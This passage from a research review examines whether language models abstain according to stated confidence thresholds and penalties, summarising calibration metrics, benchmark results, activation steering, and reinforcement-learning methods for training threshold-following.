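| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemma 3n | 88% | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.07 | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.03 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Every score rose by 0.31 to 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can often state their uncertainty accurately but fail to act on it.

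### Poor decisions or poor confidence?

The results on Humanity's Last Exam support only part of that conclusion. Every score in the last column is still below 0, the score for always abstaining, even though Wang and colleagues applied the rule exactly. The scores are negative because the models' stated confidence was poorly calibrated, with calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85. GPT-4.1-mini stated 91% confidence on average, but its figures imply that only about 10% of its answers were correct.

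The largest improvement is weak evidence of self-knowledge. GPT-5-nano's score rose almost to 0, but at thresholds above 0.9, low stated confidence is enough to remove the losses, even if it carries no information about which answers are right. A model that stated 50% for every answer would have scored exactly 0, because the rule would have withheld them all.

Qwen3-Next Thinking has the lowest regret in the table but one of the larger losses. Its stated confidence averaged 94%, so when it answered, answering was often the right choice given that confidence, but the confidence was inaccurate. Policy consistency and regret don't measure this error because both are calculated as if the stated confidence were the true chance of being right. A model that always answers and always states 100% has a policy consistency of 1 and a regret of 0 at every penalty, however many mistakes it makes.

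The other two benchmarks help to separate bad decisions from bad confidence. These four results are again averages over penalties of 10 or more.

| Model and benchmark | Mean stated confidence | ECE | Policy consistency | Score, own decisions | Score, rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, GPQA Diamond | 68% | 0.09 | 0.005 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5-mini, GPQA Diamond | 86% | 0.09 | 0.160 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
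| GPT-5-nano, GSM8K | 81% | 0.16 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3n, GSM8K | 99.8% | 0.15 | 0.982 | −0.106 | −0.099 |

GPQA Diamond is the better test of Wang and colleagues' conclusion because some of the models were fairly well calibrated on it. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 68%, with a calibration error of only 0.09, so it should have abstained on nearly every question at these penalties. Its decisions matched its stated confidence on only 0.5% of questions, even though that confidence was accurate enough to use.

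With the rule applied, three of the ten models scored above 0 on GPQA Diamond, and the best scored 0.007. That is a small gain over abstaining, though the largest possible gain is also small. A model that answered every question correctly would score only 1 − t, which is 0.09 at a penalty of 10 and 0.01 at a penalty of 100.

On GSM8K, low policy consistency was harmless. GPT-5-nano got about 97% of these school mathematics problems right, but its stated confidence was only 81%. That confidence called for abstaining, but its accuracy justified answering, so applying the rule slightly lowered its score. Gemma 3n followed its stated confidence 98% of the time and still lost points, because that confidence was almost 100% while it got about 85% of the problems right.

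RiskEval provides good evidence that the models it tested did not adjust to the stated penalty. Its evidence that they had the information they needed to adjust is good for a few models on one benchmark but poor on Humanity's Last Exam.

### What does the number measure?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal confidence might fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does. Alternatively, the stated number might reflect how ready the model is to stand by an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

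*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this with eight models. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that it would later be able to abstain. It then saw its answer again and chose between committing to it and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale.

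Part of such a gap could arise simply because a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some cut-off. Its confidence would then predict abstention better than correctness, which also depends on luck. To allow for this, Kumaran took four models that answer without step-by-step reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that their token probabilities (the probabilities they assign to the possible answers) could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance.

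Stated confidence and decisions were clearly connected in Kumaran's study, whereas RiskEval found a large gap between them. The two results are compatible because Kumaran's prompts set no threshold, so they did not test where the models placed their cut-offs.

Moon tested whether stated confidence was connected to answering in small open models with a stated threshold. The models answered only 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than below it. Their stated confidence was almost always close to its maximum, so it could not have been a good basis for deciding when to answer, even if the models had used it that way.

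Outright contradictions seem to be rare. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) describes a test in which models could keep or withdraw an answer and also bet on whether it was correct. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew its answer and bet that it was correct on 32.6% of the questions, but no other model did so on more than 0.6%.

### The Behavioral Alignment Score

ECE and AUROC do not account for how serious an error is. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that does, the Behavioral Alignment Score. It assumes that someone will apply a threshold to the model's stated confidence, and averages the resulting scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

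Suppose a model states confidence s. Its answer goes through at every threshold up to s and is withheld above that. A right answer earns 1 point wherever it goes through, so its average over all thresholds is s. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) at each threshold up to s. Adding up these losses by integration gives s + ln(1 − s), where ln is the natural logarithm. So, for each answer:

- score if right = s
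- score if wrong = s + ln(1 − s)

BAS is the average over all answers. Its maximum is 1, it has no minimum, and a model that always states 0% confidence scores 0. The scores below are for the question about the station's opening year, where the model's candidate has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.29 |
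| 70% | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 | −0.39 |

In general, the honest report gets the highest expected score. If p is the true chance of being right and s is the stated confidence, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). Its slope is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero only when s = p.

The Brier score also rewards honesty, but it treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. Suppose two models each give one right answer and one wrong one. The first states 99.9% confidence in both answers, and the second states 0.1%. Both have a Brier score of 0.50, but the first has a BAS of −2.45 and the second has a BAS of almost exactly 0. Acting on the second model's stated confidence would mean withholding nearly every answer, which neither helps nor harms.

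Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues tested twelve models on SimpleQA, MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions) and problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Here are six of the models.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA BAS | MedQA BAS | AIME accuracy | AIME BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 0.53 | −0.48 | 0.76 | 67% | 0.45 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12% | 0.59 | −0.66 | 0.74 | 75% | 0.57 |
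| GPT-4o | 21% | 0.71 | −1.30 | 0.70 | 12% | −5.06 |
| Mistral Medium | 20% | 0.69 | −1.26 | 0.57 | 30% | −1.42 |
| Mistral Small | 11% | 0.83 | −1.63 | 0.47 | 5% | −1.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19% | 0.68 | −2.97 | 0.57 | 8% | −3.81 |

All twelve models had a BAS below 0 on SimpleQA and above 0 on MedQA. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same accuracy, ECE and area under the risk–coverage curve (0.75 and 0.74). But Llama's BAS was far lower because it stated almost 100% confidence in more of its wrong answers. On AIME, GPT-4o got more problems right than Mistral Small, but its BAS was much worse for the same reason.

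A model can get a positive BAS without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model with accuracy a that stated exactly a for every answer would score a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a). GPT-4o was 91.3% accurate on MedQA and scored 0.70, the same score the formula gives for stating 91.3% every time. On SimpleQA, DeepSeek-R1 scored −0.48 but would have scored 0.05 if it had stated its overall accuracy for every answer.

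How a model is asked for its confidence greatly affects its BAS. When Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues asked five of the models for three candidate answers with probabilities, Llama's BAS on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25 and GPT-4o mini's from −3.86 to −0.42. Accuracy hardly changed, and all five models' BAS remained negative.

They also recalibrated the stated confidence, using 1,000 questions with known answers to learn how often the model was right at each confidence level. This reduced Llama's ECE from 68% to 1.5% and raised its BAS to 0.02. Llama would also have scored about 0.02 by stating 19% confidence, equal to its accuracy, for every answer. Recalibration stopped the overconfidence but did little to help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

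Under BAS, the penalty for a wrong answer at 100% confidence would be infinite, so Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues treat any confidence above 99.99% as 99.99%. This makes the worst score for one answer −8.2. With a cap of 99.9%, it would be −5.9. Scores like GPT-4o's on AIME therefore depend partly on the choice of cap.

The more important limit is that BAS does not use the model's own decisions to answer or abstain. A model that stated honest probabilities but ignored every threshold would lose no points. BAS measures how useful those probabilities would be to a system that applied the threshold for the model.

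### What stated confidence is good for

Stated confidence that is too high overall can still help filter out wrong answers if it tends to be lower for them than for right ones. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports a pilot study in which GPT-6 Luna had to choose the correct legal holding (a court's ruling on a point of law) from a list. When the list contained no correct holding, the model still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Withholding every answer below 90% confidence greatly reduced these wrong picks. However, the right cut-off was not obvious in advance, and finding one requires testing the model on questions with known answers.

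Zong and colleagues had similar success on PopQA. GPT-5 mini was wrong on 53% of its answers when it answered nearly everything. Keeping only the 56% of answers with the highest stated confidence reduced the error rate to 32%, compared with 36% for Zong and colleagues' own prompt at the same coverage. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, filtering by stated confidence gave an error rate of 57%, compared with 61% for token probabilities at equal coverage.

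How well filtering by stated confidence works depends on the model. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a private multiple-choice test, Brier scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Anyone who plans to use this method has to check it for their model and kind of question.

Stated confidence also helps to explain a failed test of behaviour. If a model answers too often at t = 0.9, its stated confidence on the wrong answers suggests where the fault is. Confidence around 60% would mean that the model reported its doubts but answered anyway. If the figure were around 95%, the model would not have reported any doubts, so applying the rule to its stated confidence would not help.

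Asking for a confidence rating can change the behaviour under test, though. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from their prompt, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%, and it became worse at choosing which answers to withhold. A tester who wants to measure both behaviour and stated confidence should therefore record the model's decision first and ask for its confidence in a later turn, as Moon did.

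## Do models answer more selectively when told to be stricter?

Most models answer more selectively, but their precision usually stays below the strictest thresholds. In most experiments, they answer fewer questions as the stated threshold rises, and a slightly larger share of their answers is correct. In RiskEval, however, the models' behaviour hardly changed.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, gave several models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in four phases. The models had to answer in the first phase and could abstain in the second. In the third, the researchers altered one model's internal signals, and in the fourth they stated confidence thresholds from 0% to 100%.

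### From forced answers to free abstention

Each question came from SimpleQA and had four options: the right answer, a similar wrong one, a dissimilar one and an unrelated one. For a question about who won an engineering award in 2010, the options included Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". A model that can rule out only "Golden Gate" has a one in three chance of guessing right, so some right answers in this test are lucky guesses.

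In the first phase, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen option. They then rescaled these probabilities using another 1,000 questions, so that answers with 80% confidence would be right about 80% of the time. In their results, "confidence" means this rescaled probability, not a number the model generates as text.

In the second phase, the models could abstain and were given a plain warning to do so if no option was clearly correct. GPT-4o got 30.0% of the questions right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the other 56.6%. Its coverage was therefore 43.4% and its precision was 30.0/43.4 = 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

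| Model | Forced-answer accuracy | Coverage | Precision | Abstention informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 43.4% | 69.1% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 65.8% | 56.2% | 71.4% | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 18.0% | 76.7% | 0.07 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 72.8% | 57.1% | 0.06 |

The coverage and precision figures here are calculated from the published shares of right, wrong and withheld answers. The paper's supplement sometimes gives figures that don't match those shares. For example, it lists DeepSeek's coverage as 83%, although DeepSeek abstained on 82% of the questions.

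Precision rose for all four models, but not by much. GPT-4o withheld more than half of its answers, and its precision rose by about 5 points. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, it withheld about 337 right answers and 229 wrong ones, so about 60% of the withheld answers were right.

The last column shows how well each model chose what to withhold. Zong and colleagues call this measure abstention informedness and define it as

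share of wrong answers withheld + share of right answers kept − 1

The score is 1 if the model withholds all its wrong answers and no right ones, and 0 on average if it abstains at random. GPT-4o withheld about 63% of its wrong answers and kept 47% of its right ones, which gives 0.10. All four models did only slightly better than random. Lucky guesses explain part of this, since no model can predict which of its guesses will be right.

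When GPT-4o's confidence was 10 points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested three other possible influences: the difficulty of the question, how closely Wikipedia articles matched it, and its topic and wording. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any of these.

But confidence was only loosely related to both whether models abstained and whether their answers were right. On the test questions, its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was between 0.63 and 0.75. These two weak relationships explain how models can use their confidence to decide when to abstain and still withhold many right answers.

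The same warning also led to very different cut-offs. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain at a confidence of 77%, DeepSeek at 74%, Qwen at about 68% and Gemma at 38%. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. The results therefore describe models that responded to the warning, and are weaker evidence of how many models would respond.

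### Changing confidence inside the model

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't prove that low confidence causes a model to abstain. In the third phase, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this with activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally (its activations) while it processes a prompt. They used Gemma 3 because its internal activations are accessible. The method had three steps:

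1. They chose 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly.
2. They subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first. The difference served as a "high-confidence" pattern.
3. They added or subtracted this pattern while Gemma worked on 500 other questions.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. It abstained on 66.5% when the pattern was subtracted most strongly, and on 7.0% when the pattern was added most strongly.

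This shows that the pattern affects abstention, but it is weaker evidence about confidence. The experimenters chose the two groups by comparing Gemma's preference for its best answer with its preference for abstaining, so the pattern may partly represent a readiness to abstain for any reason, not just low confidence.

They also estimated that 67% of the effect came from probability shifting from abstaining towards the real answers. That estimate doesn't resolve the problem, because the shift they measured includes the probability of abstaining, which largely determines whether the model abstains.

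Steering also had little effect on selectivity. Gemma's precision was 53.7% when it answered 93% of the questions and only 59.2% when it answered a third of them.

### GPT-4o at eleven thresholds

The fourth phase directly tests behavioural calibration by prompting the model to answer only if it is more than T% confident, with T ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, but its precision rose by only about 1.1 percentage points for every 10-point increase in T. If it started near its forced-answer accuracy of 64%, its precision would have reached only about 74% at a threshold of 90%.

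Kumaran, Daw and colleagues summarised each model's behaviour with a fitted rule. Its centre is the indifference threshold, the value of T at which the model is equally likely to answer and abstain:

indifference threshold = shift + scale × confidence

The scale is how far the indifference threshold moves when confidence rises by one point. The shift raises or lowers the threshold by the same amount at every confidence level. For a perfectly calibrated model, the scale is 1 and the shift is 0, so the indifference threshold equals the model's confidence.

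For GPT-4o, the scale was 1.80 and the shift was −97.6. At 80% confidence, the indifference threshold was therefore

−97.6 + 1.80 × 80 ≈ 46

When GPT-4o had an 80% chance of being right and the prompt required only a 46% chance, it was as likely to abstain as to answer, although it should have answered every time.

A third number, the softness, describes how gradually the model switches from answering to abstaining:

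chance of abstaining = 1/(1 + e^(−(T − indifference threshold)/softness))

A model with a softness near 0 would switch abruptly from answering to abstaining. GPT-4o's softness was 31 points, so it still answered about 27% of the time at 31 points above the indifference threshold. This table shows the fitted rule's predictions at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Indifference threshold | Abstains at T = 0 | Abstains at T = 50 | Abstains at T = 90 |
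|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 42% | 78% | 93% |
| 80% | 46% | 18% | 53% | 80% |
| 95% | 73% | 9% | 32% | 63% |

A model that followed the instruction exactly would abstain in only two of these nine cases, at 60% and 80% confidence when T = 90. GPT-4o withheld many answers that it should have given. At T = 90, it also gave a fifth of its 80%-confidence answers when it should have withheld them all, which helps to explain why its precision rose so slowly.

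GPT-4o's caution may have come partly from the prompt, which let it consult an "oracle" instead of saying "I don't know".

### How much do models differ?

The other three models also abstained more at higher thresholds, but their fitted rules were quite different.

| Model | Scale | Shift | Softness | Indifference threshold at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly calibrated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
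| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31.0 | 46% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 29.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39.3 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 16.6 | 54% |

DeepSeek looks almost perfectly calibrated here, but its switch from answering to abstaining is the most gradual. At 80% confidence, it would abstain about 13% of the time at T = 0 and still answer about 41% of the time at T = 90.

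The published indifference thresholds also leave out a term for how easy the question is. This makes little difference for GPT-4o. If the fit used the difficulty scores on their original 0-to-1 scale, adding the term for a question of average difficulty raises DeepSeek's threshold from 76% to about 96%, which would mean that DeepSeek answered too readily at 80% confidence.

Gemma's results depended on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt that worked for the other three models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third at higher thresholds. Thirteen of the 20 paraphrases made it abstain on more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%, where it should always abstain.

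The chosen paraphrase meant almost the same thing as the original prompt. The original instruction was to answer if more than T% confident of being judged right, and the paraphrased instruction was to answer should confidence be above T%. Gemma could therefore follow a threshold to some extent, but a tester who tried only the original prompt would have concluded that it could not.

Some models may also switch abruptly from answering to abstaining as prompts get stricter. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which a model answered a question and then chose whether to show the user its answer or abstain. In preliminary runs, the model almost never abstained under looser prompts and almost always did under stricter ones, so the experimenters settled on a threshold of 60%.

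In one task, the model had to say which of two cities had more people. With only two options, it should be at least 50% confident in its best guess, so it should answer every question at any threshold below 50%. At a stricter threshold, it should abstain on almost everything only if it is seldom that confident.

All four models in the DeepMind study are now old and had to answer without reasoning first, so the results may not carry over to current models, which usually reason at length.

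### Newer models and free-text answers

Kalai and colleagues tested more recent models in February 2026, with free-text answers to SimpleQA questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the threshold rose from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

Their results also show how much it helps to state the scoring rule. In both columns, each wrong answer loses one point, but the prompt mentioned the scoring only in the second.

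| Model | Score, scoring not stated | Score, scoring stated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

All four scores rose, so the models made some use of the rule. Grok 4 improved the most, because without the rule it had been wrong almost as often as right.

At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four scores were below zero, so each model would have done better by abstaining on every question.

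Kalai and colleagues describe this as strong overconfidence. That fits the results, because a model whose "95% sure" answers are right only 70% of the time could follow every threshold, abstain more as the threshold rises, and still lose points. But a model with accurate confidence could get the same scores if it didn't lower its coverage enough as the threshold rose. The experiment did not measure confidence, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

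These models answered too often, whereas GPT-4o withheld too many answers in the multiple-choice test. The two experiments used different models, prompts and answer formats, so they don't show that newer models answer more readily.

No one seems to have published a test of this kind on the leading models released since mid-2026. Moon published results in November 2026, but for small open models.

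### Do announced payoffs work?

A prompt can also announce points for each outcome and leave the model to work out the threshold. Zong and colleagues did this in I-CALM. If a right answer earns R points, a wrong one loses β and an abstention earns γ, answering pays when the chance of being right is above

(β + γ)/(R + β)

They tried some extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini, with questions from PopQA. The first row shows their usual payoffs, and each other row changes one number. Most of the coverage figures are calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers that the model withheld.

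| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | Coverage | Precision | Abstention informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 69% | 58% | 0.38 |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% | 56% | 0.34 |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% | 58% | 0.38 |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 43% | 72% | 0.45 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have stopped almost all answers, but coverage did not change. Raising the reward for abstaining had much more effect.

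Even so, the model responded too little to the reward. In the last row, abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, so the model should never have answered, but it answered 43% of the questions. Such a large reward for abstaining is unusual, and the model may have responded as if the user still wanted answers. Either way, this row shows only that the reward pushed the model in the right direction, not that the model calculated a threshold.

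Results from the other main part of the I-CALM prompt support the same conclusion. This part lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Adding them reduced GPT-5 mini's coverage from 68% to 56% and raised its precision from 58% to 64%. The principles don't change the payoffs, so a model that followed the scoring rule would answer the same number of questions with or without them.

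For Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding the principles improved abstention informedness more than adding the reward did. The models seem to have responded to a general instruction to be careful at least as much as to the numerical reward. Such an instruction is useful to someone who wants fewer wrong answers, but it gives little control over the cut-off between answering and abstaining.

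The models chose fairly well when to abstain. With the full prompt, informedness was 0.44 for GPT-5 mini, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.49 for Llama, well above the figures for the DeepMind study. Zong and colleagues also tested five models on three question sets, and the full prompt gave the highest informedness in 14 of the 15 combinations. PopQA has no answer options to guess from, which probably explains some of the difference between the studies.

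### Why was the response flat in RiskEval?

Wang and colleagues varied the penalty in RiskEval from 0.1 to 100, which moves the threshold from 9% to 99%. The ten models they tested kept answering almost every question. The four main studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Percentage threshold in the prompt? | Confidence rating | Answer format | Response to a stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
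| Kumaran, Daw and colleagues | Yes | Silent, before the answer | Multiple choice | Coverage fell, though Gemma needed a new prompt |
| Kalai and colleagues | Yes, in their published example | None | Free text | Coverage fell, but precision stayed too low |
| Zong and colleagues | No | Stated with the answer | Free text | Some for the reward, almost none for the penalty |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Stated with the answer | Both | Almost none |

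Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5-mini took part in three of these studies and behaved differently across them. In Kalai and colleagues' study, it declined most questions when the prompt did not mention scoring and answered almost all of them when told to guess. In Zong and colleagues' study, its coverage ranged from 25% to 97%, depending on the prompt. It can clearly abstain more or less often, but it hardly responded to the numerical penalties in RiskEval.

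The two studies that stated the threshold as a percentage in the prompt found a clear response, while the two that gave only points found almost no response to penalties. Models may not convert penalties into a threshold on their own before answering. The arithmetic can't be too hard for them, since the same models solve most of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

Kalai and colleagues got similar results with error penalties and abstention rewards in a small comparison, which seems to count against this explanation. But their published example of a penalty prompt also states the threshold. If the prompts in that comparison did the same, the models didn't have to work out the threshold from the penalty, and the comparison is weak evidence about prompts like those in RiskEval.

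**Confidence rating.** Wang and colleagues asked for a confidence rating in both of their prompts. A model that can write "60% confident" next to its answer may abstain less because the rating already serves as a warning. The best evidence for this is that GPT-5 mini abstained far more often when Zong and colleagues removed the request for a rating. Coverage can still change when a rating is requested, though, as it did with the reward in their other prompts.

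The DeepMind prompt also asked for a rating but told the model not to print it. That may have helped by making the model consider its confidence without giving it another way to express doubt. But the models had to reply with a single digit and no reasoning, so there is no way to check whether they made the rating.

Answer format is unlikely to be the main reason for the conflict. A multiple-choice test can list abstaining as an option, which might make it easier to choose, but Kalai and colleagues saw coverage fall with free-text answers, and Wang and colleagues saw almost no change on GPQA Diamond, which is multiple choice. GPQA was not a pure test of the format, though, because the RiskEval prompt asked for an answer "in your own words".

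**Difficulty and type of question.** On GSM8K, answering nearly every question was often the right choice because the problems were easy. That does not explain why stricter instructions barely changed how selectively models answered on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, where they made many mistakes. Many problems in these two sets require reasoning, whereas SimpleQA and PopQA ask for single facts. Models may detect an unfamiliar name more easily than an error in their own reasoning. This is a guess, because none of the four studies used both types of question with the same prompt.

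Overconfidence is a better explanation for the negative scores that Kalai and colleagues found than for the flat response in RiskEval. A model that is 90% sure of every answer should answer every question up to a penalty of 9. Several models in RiskEval stated about 90% confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, so answering at low and moderate penalties was consistent with their stated confidence. But they kept answering at a penalty of 100, which requires 99% confidence. GPT-5-nano stated only 51% on average and still answered.

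The missing percentage and the request for a rating look like the most likely causes. These results can't separate the two, because both studies that left out the percentage also asked for a rating.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The easiest first step would be to run GPT-5-mini on the RiskEval prompt, changing one thing at a time. Adding "so abstain if you are less than 91% likely to be right" at a penalty of 10 would test whether the wording matters. Removing the request for a rating would test the other main explanation.

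A full experiment would combine three conditions:

- how the prompt states the threshold: as a penalty, as a percentage or as both
- when the model rates its confidence: never, in the same reply or in a later turn
- what kind of question it answers: a single fact or a problem to work through.

This makes 18 combinations. Testing them all at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with 500 questions of each kind, would take 36,000 replies per model. The two kinds of question should have similar forced-answer accuracy, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for an effect of question type. Each explanation predicts a different result.

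| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Models don't convert penalties into thresholds | Coverage falls with a percentage but stays flat with a penalty alone |
| A stated rating takes the place of abstaining | Coverage falls unless the rating is in the same reply |
| Models overlook doubts about their own reasoning | Coverage falls for single facts but stays flat for worked problems |
| Models are overconfident | Wrong answers remain at strict thresholds, and the model later rates most of them above the threshold |

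More than one of these explanations could be true. An experiment could also vary the answer format by asking the same questions in free-text and multiple-choice form. It would also need several paraphrases of each prompt, since Gemma's results show that a single wording can completely hide a model's response to stricter instructions.

Moon's experiment comes closest to this design. Some prompts state only a penalty of 1, 3 or 4, some state a percentage, and others paraphrase the same 75% threshold. The experiment asks for confidence in a later turn, so the rating can't affect the decision whether to answer. But the models have at most 8 billion parameters and almost always state close to the maximum confidence. If such a model answers equally often at every caution level, overconfidence alone could be the reason, so the same prompts need testing on models whose stated confidence varies more.

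The experiment should also test for excessive caution. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), a study of "risk-informing" prompts, has a useful design for this. Its multiple-choice prompts give the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, in four main settings. If a refusal scores 0, the thresholds are as follows.

| Right | Wrong | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −8 | 89% |
| +1 | −4 | 80% |
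| +4 | −1 | 20% |
| +8 | −1 | 11% |

The last two thresholds are below 25%, the chance of blindly guessing right among four options, so any refusal there is a clear mistake. RiskEval's higher penalties mainly reveal models that answer too much, but these settings would also reveal a model that abstains when the prompt requires very little certainty, as GPT-4o did in the DeepMind test.

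## Should the model apply the threshold, or a system outside it?

For short factual questions, an external threshold is usually the better choice if the builder has a few hundred questions with known answers, like the ones users will ask. Adjusting it reliably changes coverage, and at equal coverage, systems with an external threshold have usually given fewer wrong answers than models trained to abstain. But training a model to follow a threshold stated in its prompt failed in 2025 and worked in October 2026, so the external threshold may not keep this advantage.

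There are three main designs.

| Design | What the developer trains | What applies the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trained decision | The model's choice to answer or abstain at the threshold in the prompt | The model |
| Trained confidence | The confidence that the model states with each answer | A system outside the model |
| Outside score | Nothing about confidence in the answering model, though a separate scorer may need training | A system outside the model |

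### Training a model to obey the threshold

In a study released in December 2025, Wu and colleagues at ByteDance Seed first tried training a model to decide for itself whether to answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The prompt for each problem stated a random threshold t between 0 and 1 and the penalty for a wrong answer. A right answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), so behavioural calibration was the best possible policy.

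The model did not learn to apply the threshold t. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, its refusal rate barely depended on t. It refused too often even at t = 0, where it should always answer, and often got fewer problems right than a model trained with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. Wrong answers became rarer during training, but the ratio of right to wrong answers did not rise with the threshold. Wu and colleagues concluded that random thresholds made the training signal too noisy.

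*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026), also from ByteDance Seed, gives a more specific explanation. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same prompt several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Suppose a model answers eight times and is right six times.

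| | t = 0.5, right | t = 0.5, wrong | t = 0.9, right | t = 0.9, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | −1 | 1 | −9 |
| Minus the group average | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | −7.5 |
| Divided by the standard deviation | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.58 | −1.73 |

The penalty is nine times larger at t = 0.9, but the division cancels the difference. The same happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome. Groups containing right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some information about the threshold, but these groups were rare and became rarer during training.

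This arithmetic may also explain the refusals at low thresholds. At t = 0.01, a wrong answer loses only about 0.01 points. But in a group of four wrong answers and four abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation encourages abstaining as strongly as it would at t = 0.99.

He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Penalties near t = 1 could then dominate training, so they multiplied all the rewards at a given threshold by (1 − t)^b and raised b steadily from 0 to 1. This factor is always positive, so it doesn't change when answering is better than abstaining. With b fixed at 0, the abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 1, the reward is 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, a difference of 1 at every threshold, and the threshold again had no effect on the model's behaviour.

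With the new method, raising t from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate across eight benchmarks from about 19% to 49% and its precision from about 68% to 81%. In a test on AIME problems with thresholds 0.01 apart, abstention rose fairly steadily and continued to rise between 0.90 and 0.95, beyond the range used in training. When He and colleagues repeated the 2025 method, it gave almost the same results at different thresholds.

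The model's cut-offs were still too low for hard questions, since its precision was 81%, well short of the 90% threshold. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, a larger, 30-billion-parameter model got only 8% of questions right when it had to answer. Its average score over the thresholds was −0.13, so it would have done better by always abstaining.

Moon used a simpler method, fine-tuning the open model OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of test questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at t = 0.3, although a lower threshold should make it answer more. Training on four thresholds largely corrected this, with coverage of 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised coverage at t = 0.75 to 93%, so a trained decision can depend on the exact wording of the prompt. He et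 al. trained and tested their model with one prompt template, so their results don't show whether it has the same weakness.

### From a threshold reward to a confidence reward

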